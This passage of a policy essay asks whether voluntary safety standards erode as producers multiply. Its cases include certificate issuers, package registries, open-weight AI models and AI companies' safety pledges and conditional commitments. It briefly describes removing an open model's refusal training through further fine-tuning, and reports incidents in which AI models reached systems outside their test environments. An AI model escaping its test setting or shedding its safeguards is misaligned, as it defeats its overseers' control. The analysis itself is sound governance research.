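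Similar licences have done better in AI. Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) forbid certain uses, such as harassment or disinformation. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Of the nearly 650,000 models that had a licence, about 12.1 per cent (roughly 79,000) restricted harmful uses, while 61.5 per cent (roughly 400,000) had an ordinary open-source licence. An earlier count had put the restricted share above 20 per cent around the end of 2023. If the two counts are comparable, the number of restricted models kept growing, but more slowly than the number of unrestricted ones.

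Some of the best-known model families, including Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, had restrictions on use when McDuff and colleagues wrote. Others, such as Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi, did not, so a user who disliked one developer's terms could choose another's model. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had restricted its earlier models, released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which allows any use. Competition for users may explain the change, though restrictions are also easy to drop when nobody enforces them.

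Enforcement is the main weakness of these licences. McDuff and colleagues call tools for tracking compliance "severely lacking". Software can find somebody's code in a program, but it usually can't detect what people use the program for. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted a Llama model for military use. Meta replied that its terms forbade this, but the company could not take the model back.

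### Forking

Users who object to a restriction can often escape it without breaking any rule by maintaining a separate version of the program, called a fork. An open-source licence must let people modify the program and distribute the result, and a maintainer who later changes the terms can't in practice withdraw the copies already in circulation.

The Hippocratic License grew out of a dispute over a government contract. In September 2019 the programmer Seth Vargo learned that Chef, a software company, had a contract with the US immigration enforcement agency, and he deleted Chef Sugar, a free add-on that many of Chef's customers relied on. The company soon restored it from a copy. As It's FOSS explains, the developer of an open-source project can't stop others from forking it and continuing to develop it. Protest worked better than deletion, and within days, after criticism from its employees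 and others, Chef announced that it would not renew the contract.

Commercial restrictions have not worked any better for companies. In March 2024 the owner of Redis, a widely used database, adopted terms that limited how cloud companies could sell it as a service. About a week later, the Linux Foundation announced a fork called Valkey, backed by Amazon and Google, among others. Redis offered an open-source licence again in 2025.

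Forking takes work, because somebody has to fix bugs in the new version. A maintainer whose updates everyone needs therefore keeps some influence. The Open Source Definition also allows a licence to require that altered versions use a different name. These two things may keep most users with the original, but they offer little protection against a determined wrongdoer, who can keep using an old copy, as anyone could with the encryption code that programmers published in the 1990s.

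### How browser makers control certificate issuers

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that the site's encryption key belongs to that web address. Anyone can produce a certificate with free software, but it is of very little use unless the browser trusts the issuer that signed it. Each browser relies on a list of trusted issuers that a software company maintains.

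A careless certificate issuer puts other issuers' customers at risk. *Tracing Your Roots* (Ma, Austgen and colleagues, 2021) points out that one compromised issuer can impersonate nearly any website, even one that bought its certificate elsewhere. In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, and forged certificates for Google and other large sites. The major browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days of each other.

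Before the DigiNotar attack, the certificate industry had looked like a good example of self-regulation eroding as new producers entered. *Non-governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet* (Grindal, Mueller and Srivastava, 2024) recounts that cheap certificates from newer issuers had turned the trade into a high-volume, low-margin business. In 2005 established issuers met browser makers in New York, partly hoping to eliminate the cheap certificates. The meeting led to the CA/Browser Forum, which at first did little to regulate how issuers worked. After the attack, the forum adopted minimum requirements for all publicly trusted certificates, which took effect in July 2012.

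By July 2023 the forum had 55 issuers and 11 software makers as voting members. A proposal needs support from two-thirds of the issuers that vote and a majority of the software makers, so the issuers can formally block any rule. In 2019 they blocked Google's proposal to shorten the life of certificates, which limits the damage from a bad one but makes customers renew more often. All seven software makers that voted were in favour, but only 35 per cent of the issuers were. Apple then announced that it would impose a 13-month limit anyway, Mozilla and Google followed, and the issuers had to comply.

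No one voted against the next big reduction. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 issuers in favour and five abstentions on a plan to cut the maximum life of a certificate in stages, eventually to 47 days. All four browser makers voted for it. The issuers may have concluded that resistance was pointless. Renewal had also become much easier because software could now do it automatically.

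Certificates became more reliable over this period. A 2018 study cited by Grindal and colleagues found errors in more than 12 per cent of certificates issued in 2012 but in only 0.02 per cent of those issued in 2017. Some of this improvement came from a change in who issued them. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that began issuing free certificates in 2015, accounted for 61 per cent of the certificates in Grindal and colleagues' 2023 sample and had an error rate close to zero. Its record counts against the idea that low-cost entrants drag standards down, although the worst issuers could still have had error rates far above the average.

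### The removal of Entrust

Entrust, an American security company, was one of the older certificate issuers. In 2020 it issued 395 certificates with "NA" where the customer's state or province should have been, and did not cancel them by the deadline. In another case that year, its certificates used a weaker signing method than Mozilla required, and Entrust at first decided to let them expire. After criticism, it promised to cancel faulty certificates on time and to encourage customers to automate renewal.

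More errors followed, including 322 certificates with the wrong legal jurisdiction. In spring 2024 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, listed a new series of failures. It considered the original mistakes relatively minor but objected to what Entrust did next, especially its decision to keep issuing certificates that it knew broke the rules. Mozilla asked Entrust for a detailed report by 7 June.

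Entrust delivered the report on the day of the deadline. On Mozilla's public mailing list, the engineer Mike Shaver compared it with the promises of 2020 and found that it repeated several of them almost word for word. Another participant complained that Entrust had been charging customers extra for the automation it was supposed to encourage.

Google acted first, announcing on 27 June that its Chrome browser would stop trusting new Entrust certificates. Chrome users visiting a site with one of these certificates would see a full-page warning. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of compliance failures and unmet commitments. Entrust's *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024) attributed the errors to a misinterpretation of the forum's requirements and described some of the errors as unrelated to security. Mozilla reached the same decision on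 31 July. *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* (Wilson, 2024) explained that Entrust's new commitments were not meaningfully different from the ones it had broken.

Both companies' browsers continued to accept certificates that Entrust issued up to a cutoff date, because rejecting them all at once would have broken the websites of customers who had done nothing wrong. According to DigiCert, a competing issuer, the last accepted issue dates were 11 November 2024 for Chrome, 15 November for Apple and 30 November for Mozilla. Existing certificates worked until they expired, so customers had months to find another issuer.

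Entrust arranged to resell other issuers' certificates, then sold its customer contracts to one of those issuers, Sectigo, in January 2025. Sectigo (2025) announced in September that it had finished moving more than half a million certificates. Entrust had lost its business as an issuer for the public web without a court case, a new law or any known theft of its keys.

The removal had less effect outside the main browsers. Participants in the discussion *Sectigo acquires Entrust business* (Rowley, 2025) noted that some other software, such as the download tool curl, copies Mozilla's list of issuers but can't apply a cut-off date, so it has to trust an issuer completely or not at all. Ma and colleagues found that this limitation led two versions of the Linux operating system to resume trusting Symantec, once the largest issuer, after browsers had partly removed it.

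### What the browser makers' power depends on

Browser makers do much of the inspection themselves. Unmitigated Risk's *Introducing the WebPKI Observatory* analyses 1,690 compliance incidents from 2014 to 2025. The organisations that run the lists of trusted issuers, mostly browser makers, found 52 per cent of the incidents, and the issuers themselves found 9 per cent. Browser makers removed 16 issuers, typically about three years after the issuer's first recorded incident.

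This oversight has become thinner, and it now depends heavily on how closely one company, Google, chooses to watch issuers. Mozilla took part in 79 per cent of incident discussions in 2017 but only 8 per cent in 2025, while the number of incidents roughly doubled. Google's Chrome team took part in 18 per cent in 2025. Chrome still acts against issuers. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* describes its May 2025 announcement that it would remove Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and NetLock of Hungary.

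Google also has a conflict of interest, because it issues certificates itself and can exclude other issuers from its browser. Grindal and colleagues argue that browser makers have no financial reason to exclude an issuer unfairly, since they don't compete in the certificate market, but Google does. *Assessing SSL/TLS Certificate Centralization* (Azevedo, Scheid and colleagues, 2025) found that Google was the second-largest issuer for popular websites in both the European Union and the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa). Most of Google's certificates are free, which weakens its motive to exclude competitors, but issuing them still makes Google harder to trust as a gatekeeper.

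Governments also have reason to worry because a gatekeeper can enforce political decisions as easily as safety rules. Azevedo and colleagues found that American issuers supplied more than three-quarters of the certificates in both groups of countries. After Russia invaded Ukraine, issuers cancelled many Russian sites' certificates because of sanctions. Russia set up its own issuer, but Chrome and Firefox don't accept its certificates, so Russians need a different browser to visit the sites that use them. A government that objects to a gatekeeper's decisions may try to move its citizens to software the gatekeeper doesn't control.

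### Package registries

Python programmers rarely write all their code themselves. They download free components, called packages, from a registry called the Python Package Index (PyPI). Anyone can publish there, and an attacker who takes over the account behind a popular package can send malicious code to everyone who installs it.

Since 1 January 2024, PyPI has required two-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password. PyPI (2024) reported in August that just over 140,000 users had set it up. That was only 16 per cent of the registry's roughly 850,000 accounts, but most of the others were probably inactive. About 80 per cent of users who had logged in since January had set it up, and the rest could not publish or change anything until they did.

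Some attacks can succeed despite the rule's high coverage. In July 2025 attackers copied the registry's website at an address with one letter changed and collected the passwords of people who logged in there. A second factor generally defeats this trick (PyPI, 2025), but a fake site can also ask for some kinds of login code and pass them on. The registry therefore added email confirmation for logins that use such codes, according to its review of the year (PyPI, 2025). That September, an attacker used a fake message to take over the account of a programmer who maintained several very popular JavaScript packages on another registry, npm, even though the account had two-factor login. Malicious versions of the packages were online for about two hours.

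Both registries could tighten their rules for everyone at once, without waiting for the programmers to agree.

### Reporting flaws without a gatekeeper

Coordinated disclosure is the norm that someone who finds a security flaw should tell the software's maintainers privately, give them time to fix it, and only then publish the details. Anyone with enough skill can find flaws, and nobody can expel a finder who ignores the norm.

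Coordinated disclosure of software flaws survives largely because both sides benefit. The finder gets public credit and sometimes a reward, and the maintainers get a chance to protect their users. A deadline also puts pressure on slow maintainers. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days for a fix. In 2022, the team said that companies had taken an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, compared with about 80 days three years earlier.

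Some people who find software flaws sell them to governments or criminals instead of reporting them privately, and a flaw can leak even when its finder does report it privately. In November 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud privately reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a vast number of programs. Instructions for exploiting it appeared publicly on 9 December, before most organisations could install a fix. Each person who reports flaws privately makes software somewhat safer overall, but a single person can reveal any particular flaw.

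### Open-weight AI models

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Developers usually train these models to refuse dangerous requests, but people who download one can remove much of that behaviour with further training, which costs a tiny fraction of what the model cost to build. The developer can't prevent this or force anyone to install a corrected version. Once somebody shares the altered model, other people can use it without special skill.

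Anyone with a copy of an open model can alter it, so a developer's safeguards are as easy to escape as a maintainer's restriction on ordinary software. Only one person has to remove them, because that person can share the altered copy with everyone who wants it. A developer can limit who downloads the model, but the limit may not last. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers. Within about a week somebody had leaked it, and it kept spreading despite Meta's requests to take down copies.

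Hosting sites provide more control than licences do. Hugging Face can delete models that break its rules, and it lets developers require users to accept terms before downloading. In early 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two models containing malicious code on the site, and Hugging Face removed them within a day. Removal protects users here much as it does on a package registry, because hardly anyone wants to download malicious code.

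Removing a model from one site is less effective when users want the model, because they can upload it elsewhere. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, banned models designed to depict real people, after pressure from payment companies. People had used many of these models to make sexual images without the subjects' consent. By July users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to the news site 404 Media.

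Browser makers succeed partly because a certificate is useless without their approval, whereas a downloaded model works without anyone's approval. Browser users also want the protection. Google explained in its notice about Entrust that a company could override the decision on its own computers, but this did little harm because few people would choose to trust a bad issuer. Someone who intends to misuse an AI model, by contrast, will want to override its safeguards. The number of gatekeepers can therefore matter more than the number of producers, as it did for certificates, but only if the product depends on the gatekeeper at the point where the harm would occur.

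Defenders of open-weight models argue that this concern has to be weighed against large benefits. Independent researchers can examine a model's inner workings and test it for flaws without the developer's permission. Hospitals can run a model without sending patients' records to another company, and small firms don't have to depend on a few large ones. Defenders also argue that the relevant risk is how much a model adds to what wrongdoers can already do with available information and closed models. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open-weight models, and recommended that the government monitor the risks instead.

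These arguments are strong for releasing models whose misuse would do limited harm, but weaker for releasing a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe, because the developer can't recall it if the release proves to be a mistake. The 2024 conclusion also concerned much less capable models, and open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by only months.

A small number of cloud companies keep some control over the largest open-weight models even after release, when anyone may copy them. These models need far more computing power than a home computer has, so most people use them through cloud companies, which can monitor use and refuse customers. The companies will lose this control for any given level of capability once a model that capable can run on people's own computers.

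## Records of AI companies' safety pledges

Developers have little control over an open-weight model after its release, so much depends on what they do beforehand. Since 2023, the leading AI companies have publicly promised to take precautions such as testing models for dangerous abilities and guarding them against theft. At first, no law required them to make these promises. Some companies also named conditions under which they would stop developing a model.

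### Who signed what

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, and Apple followed in July 2024, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues' *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect.

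The July text covered only models more powerful than any on the market, so a company that trailed the leaders could have signed it without ever building a model it covered. For the September round, the White House widened the scope to any model more powerful than the signatory's own previous best. In this case, bringing in more companies led to a broader text rather than a weaker one.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies on how they would evaluate their models for severe risks and address those risks. They included Samsung of South Korea, Mistral AI of France and Zhipu of China. Four more companies joined later. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published policies. Ten came from the original sixteen companies, so by this count the other six had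 not kept their promise.

The newest joint pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026 by President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor then checks it again, and a committee of independent directors oversees the process.

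Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch at which the executives agreed to it, according to Stan's *'This is a start'* (2026). The accord had no penalties, and it had no timetable until the White House announced some dates on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company should have an internal safety team and an external auditor, and should announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* adds that the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

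The accord has six signatories, down from twenty in the Seoul group, but it asks for things that the 2023 commitments did not, such as an outside auditor, and schemes that demand more usually attract fewer members. Microsoft and Amazon signed both earlier pledges but not the accord, and staying out did not release them from their earlier promises.

The accord followed a series of incidents in which models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached systems outside their test environments. The chemical industry adopted Responsible Care under similar pressure after Bhopal. However, the threat of legislation behind the accord seems weak. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The text says only that it may make sense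 to turn these steps into law over time. The signatories disagree about how much it settles. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

### How well companies kept the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two of the researchers answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their co-authors. A company earned a point only if its documents showed it had done what it promised.

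| Signed | Score of each company | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

The average across all 16 companies was 53 per cent. (Wang and colleagues also give lower scores for Palantir and Scale AI, but the ones in the table match their averages.)

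Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92 per cent, partly because those whose models produce neither automatically got full marks. The average was 64 per cent for public reporting, but only 35 per cent for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its dangerous abilities. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every kind of risk that the commitment lists. Every company had reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them.

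Companies scored worst on protecting model weights (a model's trained parameters) from theft, averaging either 17 or 23 per cent, depending on which of two conflicting scores for Palantir is right. Some may protect their weights well but say little about it, since details could help a thief. Apart from the pledge on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence of compliance, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke a pledge.

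Half the companies scored zero on another commitment, to reward outsiders who report flaws in AI systems. Secrecy is a poor excuse for these scores, because a reward that nobody knows about won't attract any reports. The eight companies that scored zero had all signed after the first round, while each of the original seven earned at least some credit.

### Why did later signers score lower?

The gap between the first two groups resembles the record of WasteWise, the recycling scheme in which late joiners reported their results less often than early ones. The gap might mean that a pledge loses force as more companies sign it, but several other explanations are possible.

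Time to comply explains little of the gap in scores between the first group of companies and the September group. The September group signed less than two months after the first, and both had more than 15 months to comply before Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence. Apple had only five months, so its score is harder to interpret.

Company size doesn't explain the scores well either. Apple, IBM and Nvidia were much bigger than Anthropic, a start-up founded in 2021, but all three scored well below it.

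The questions may be unfair to some companies. Wang and colleagues point out that it makes little sense to ask a company that hardly develops models to protect model weights better. The questions on labelling, however, favoured companies without audio or image models by giving them points automatically. Leaving out both sets of questions lowers the average to 68 per cent for the first group and 40 per cent for the September group. This widens the gap from 24 to 28 percentage points, so these two commitments can't account for it. Other questions may still favour companies that release large general-purpose models and publish long reports about them.

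Scores differed most clearly between companies at the frontier and the rest. Six of the signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models. They had the six highest scores and averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten. Inflection, which signed in the first round but never joined the forum, scored no better than Adobe or Stability AI. Membership itself earned most of the six a point for sharing information about risks, but one point in thirty is a small part of the difference.

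The most likely explanation is therefore that the pledge spread to companies whose business it suited less. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices already matched the commitments better. If so, their high scores may partly reflect what they would have done anyway. The researchers did not score any companies that had refused to sign, so it is impossible to tell how much signing changed companies' behaviour.

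This pattern only weakly supports the hypothesis that self-regulation erodes as producers multiply. Adding companies lowered average compliance, but there is no evidence that OpenAI or Google did less because Adobe had joined. Researchers would need to compare the early signers' scores at different times to find out whether their compliance has fallen.

METR's comparison of the twelve published policies, which covers nine elements such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and conditions for halting development, shows a similar pattern. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the first three companies to publish, contain all nine elements. The other nine policies contain about seven on average. Among these, the policies of Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 also contain all nine, while Cohere's contains four. Only eight of the twelve policies include conditions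 for halting development. METR recorded only whether each element was present, so policies with the same count may differ greatly in strictness.

### Permission to do less if a rival does less

Several of these policies contain conditional commitments, which let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor is careless. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit in London, examined them in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, October 2025). The paper found that at least six companies compared their own models' risks with those of other developers' models.

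OpenAI's April 2025 policy set some of the most detailed conditions for lowering safeguards. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

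Anthropic's policy at that time had a similar clause. It required the company to acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate, but not to stay ahead of the careless rival. In its February 2025 policy, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them too. It dropped that sentence in September but kept the argument that some safeguards do society little good unless the whole industry uses them.

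The other three companies included the comparison in their definition of danger. Amazon asked whether a model gave people significantly more help than existing tools and publicly available research. Microsoft's similar comparison explicitly included open-weight models. Under such a test, each release of a capable open-weight model permanently makes later models look less dangerous.

Meta went furthest in its policy of February 2025, under which a model reached the "critical" level only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. Read literally, this means that if two companies released models equally good at helping terrorists, neither would be critical, because the terrorists could use the other one. The safeguard would no longer apply once there was a second capable producer. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the rule in practice, so the company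 may not have read it so literally.

### How one defector could trigger many

If six companies reserve the right to relax their safeguards when a competitor lacks comparable ones, and a seventh releases an equally capable model with hardly any, each of the six may conclude that its own precautions now prevent little harm. If all six then relax their safeguards, one company's decision will have weakened protections across the whole group. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the careless developer limits the damage, but a company could keep that promise by being only slightly more protective.

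Because these clauses link companies' decisions, many safeguards may fail together. More producers also mean more chances that somebody sets the process off.

Safeguards might also weaken gradually. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect, in which each company accepts an increase in risk that seems too small to matter. For example, if ten companies in turn each raise the total risk by 2 per cent, the total ends up about 22 per cent higher.

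The case for these clauses is strongest when the least careful company determines the overall risk. If a terrorist can already get everything he needs from one careless company's model, another company gains little safety by refusing him. But Williams and colleagues point out that this assumes he knows about the careless company's model, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing from using two models together. They consider the last assumption unlikely because different models have different strengths.

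The argument fails for proportional risks. If a chatbot sometimes encourages suicide, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, and a second company that drops its safeguards puts its own users at risk too. The same may be true of AI systems that escape their makers' control. If one model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping, a second model like it could double the danger, whatever the first company did.

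A company that wants to use its clause also has to judge a rival's model from outside, which is hard when developers can't always judge their own. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections because it couldn't yet tell whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. A rival may also keep some safeguards secret, and a company under commercial pressure has an incentive to assume they are inadequate.

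Liability might discourage companies from using these clauses. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to a worker who gets cancer after working at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine could argue that its own negligence made no difference, but courts in some countries would hold all five responsible. A company that has recognised a danger and taken precautions would also find it hard to claim that it couldn't have foreseen the harm.

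Williams and colleagues, writing for GovAI, think it intuitively reasonable to drop a costly precaution that no longer makes the world much safer, but they don't want the practice to become standard without more scrutiny. They also note that it would look odd in other industries. For example, an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

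Anthropic adopted its broad version of the clause in October 2024, and the other five companies had followed by the end of April 2025. DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 may have made newcomers seem more threatening, but it can't explain Anthropic's clause, which came three months earlier. The companies may also have copied one another. GovAI studied the wording of the clauses, not cases in which companies had used them, so the clauses are more evidence of how standards could erode than evidence that they have eroded.

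### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. At first, the company could loosen its restrictions in response to a rival only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024, it widened this exception to cover any developer that passed one of its danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy so that the policy hardly needed an exception.

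Anthropic had previously committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whether or not other developers did the same. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces this commitment with two lists: measures that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

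The difference between the industry-wide recommendation and Anthropic's own plan is clearest for AI that could help well-resourced teams create new biological weapons. The recommendation is for developers to make a strong argument that their models won't significantly help such teams, even if the teams try to steal them. Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats early, which could fall well short of the recommendation.

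Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against its models helping with known chemical and biological weapons, and promised to maintain or improve them. These safeguards include filtering out dangerous requests and rewarding people who find ways around the filters. Anthropic also added some new duties, such as publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Its public safety goals are not "hard commitments", and it promises only to grade its own progress towards them.

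Anthropic has revised the policy often since then, issuing four versions in the two and a half years before February 2026 and five between that February and July. Not every change weakened it. Version 3.0 defined the threshold for new biological weapons by damage far beyond that of Covid-19, while version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers damage comparable to the pandemic's. But version 3.4 also requires that the AI be able to replace scarce human experts, where before it only had to help significantly, so it is hard to say which threshold a model would reach first. Frequent revision also makes it harder for outsiders to hold a company to its promises.

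### Was Anthropic right to drop the commitment?

Anthropic describes the issue as a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused to build better safeguards while others pressed ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. In Anthropic's view, this could leave the world less safe than if that developer had kept going. The argument, made by a company that had maintained a standard, is close to the hypothesis that outsiders undermine standards.

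Gan's model of a race between AI companies supports part of this argument. In that model, a common rule reduced the risk of catastrophe far more than one company's restraint did, though that restraint was still worthwhile. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a credible promise of caution also leads rivals to slow down, so a company that makes its caution depend on others gives up some of this influence.

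Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It weakened its promise because it expected competitors to be careless, before any had forced it to choose. As with encryption exports, the prospect of competition seems to have been enough, so self-regulation can start to erode before new producers have taken any business from the firms that follow a standard.

Besides competition, Anthropic mentioned two other reasons when it announced the change: the lack of political support for regulation in the United States and the difficulty of measuring whether a model has become dangerous. In the policy, Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in detail which tests would settle that question. Either problem could have led it to revise the policy even if it had only one rival.

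Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told TIME magazine that the change was understandable but a bad sign for the world's ability to deal with catastrophic risks from AI. He welcomed the plan to publish more about risks, but thought that replacing clear thresholds with a more flexible system could let danger build up without any single moment that raised the alarm. This criticism seems fair, because a firm threshold is most useful when a company badly wants to cross it, and a company that can weigh risks against benefits afresh each time will more easily talk itself into going ahead.

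A strong pledge that a company won't keep under pressure may be worse than a modest one that it will, since the public may rely on the strong pledge and governments may see less need to act. Anthropic says the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for outside bodies to judge the safety arguments of all relevant developers. If it means this, its weaker pledge at least signals clearly that voluntary restraint won't be enough. But Anthropic also gains commercially from having fewer constraints, so its own judgement that they had stopped being useful can't settle whether they had.

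### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic did not make all its stricter promises optional. Appendix A of version 3.4 sets out three scenarios in which it accepts further obligations:

- It has a clear lead over its competitors.
- All relevant competitors have strong safeguards.
- A better safety measure is available at a similar cost.

The policy also leaves Anthropic free to pause in other cases, so the appendix sets only a minimum level of caution.

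A clear lead is harder to get with more competitors. Suppose each developer's capability is a random number between 0 and 100, and a clear lead means being at least 20 points ahead of everyone else. With two developers, each has a 32 per cent chance of a clear lead. With five, each has a 7 per cent chance, and with ten, 1 per cent. Real capabilities aren't random, and one company with far more computing power could stay ahead of any number of small rivals, so the number of competitors close to the top matters more than the total.

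The condition that every relevant competitor has strong safeguards also becomes harder to meet as the industry grows, for the same reason that full compliance becomes less likely. Anthropic must be confident that all of them have such safeguards, which requires good information about each one. A single secretive developer could therefore prevent the condition from being met, even if its safeguards were excellent.

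Whether the condition in Anthropic's promise can be met depends on which competitors count as "relevant." If only the three or four companies with the most capable models count, growth in the number of smaller developers makes little difference. If the term includes everyone who can build a model dangerous enough to matter, the condition may soon become impossible to meet. The narrow reading makes the promise more likely to bind Anthropic, but it leaves out the developers who might pose the greatest weakest-link risk.

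One promise applies when a company has a clear lead, and the other when safeguards are strong everywhere. Neither applies when several companies are closely matched and at least one is careless, yet the pressure to cut corners is probably greatest then. An industry with many capable producers is likely to spend more time in this situation than an industry with two.

By contrast, new producers could make the policy's promise about better safety measures stricter in practice. More developers could mean more people inventing safeguards, and if they share their methods, a better one is more likely to be available at a similar cost. This can't help much with precautions that are inherently expensive, such as delaying a profitable model for six months.

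### From one policy to twelve

There is also considerable evidence that these standards have not simply eroded. The number of companies with a published policy for severe risks rose from one in September 2023 to twelve by December 2025. More companies were learning to build capable models over the same period, so the simplest version of the hypothesis would have predicted a decline. The later policies had fewer elements on average, but a less complete policy is still an improvement for a company that had none.

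Some texts also became firmer. Google DeepMind removed its sentence about depending on other developers after DeepSeek's success, when competition would have given it more reason to keep the sentence. The White House commitments of 2023 provided no way to check whether companies were complying, but signatories of the 2026 accord have agreed to hire outside auditors within about three months. Responsible Care took 16 years to make independent certification compulsory, although hiring an auditor is much easier than acting on what the auditor finds.

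Parts of the voluntary standard have also become law. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, which makes it harder for a company to ignore its policy. But a developer still writes much of its own framework, so when a competitor does less, it may be able to weaken its promises without breaking the law.

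## Counts of capable AI developers and the thresholds they imply

Some of Anthropic's stricter promises depend on which competitors count as relevant. Any estimate of how many developers there can be before a safety standard breaks down also depends on this. The number of developers at the frontier may stay small while the number that can reach any fixed level of capability grows, since last year's frontier gets cheaper to match. A company worried about losing customers mostly watches the frontier, but someone who wants help with a cyberattack can use any model above a certain level.

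### Two ways to count developers

Counts at a fixed level usually use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, has listed 33 models above 10²⁵ operations, the level at which EU law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". Twelve developers made them. OpenAI had eight, Google six and Anthropic five. Inflection, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Zhipu had two each, and Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and Nvidia had one each.

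The list ends in mid-2025, so the number is probably higher now. Epoch AI searched new releases, leaderboards and popular downloads, but many developers don't disclose their compute, so it often estimated compute from a model's test scores. When it checked this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Errors of that size could change the count, since raising the threshold to 2 × 10²⁵ would shrink the list from twelve developers to eight.

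GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 with more than 10²⁶ (both ranges are 90 per cent confidence intervals). But it expects only 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly projects over 200 models above 10²⁶ by 2030, with about 11 a year near the largest run. Epoch AI's other scenarios put that yearly number anywhere from 3 to 56, so there could be many models near the frontier too.

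These forecasts count models, and one developer can make many. The developers on Epoch AI's list averaged 2.75 models each. At that rate, GovAI's range for 2028 implies 37 to 111 developers, or 19 to 56 if each makes twice as many models.

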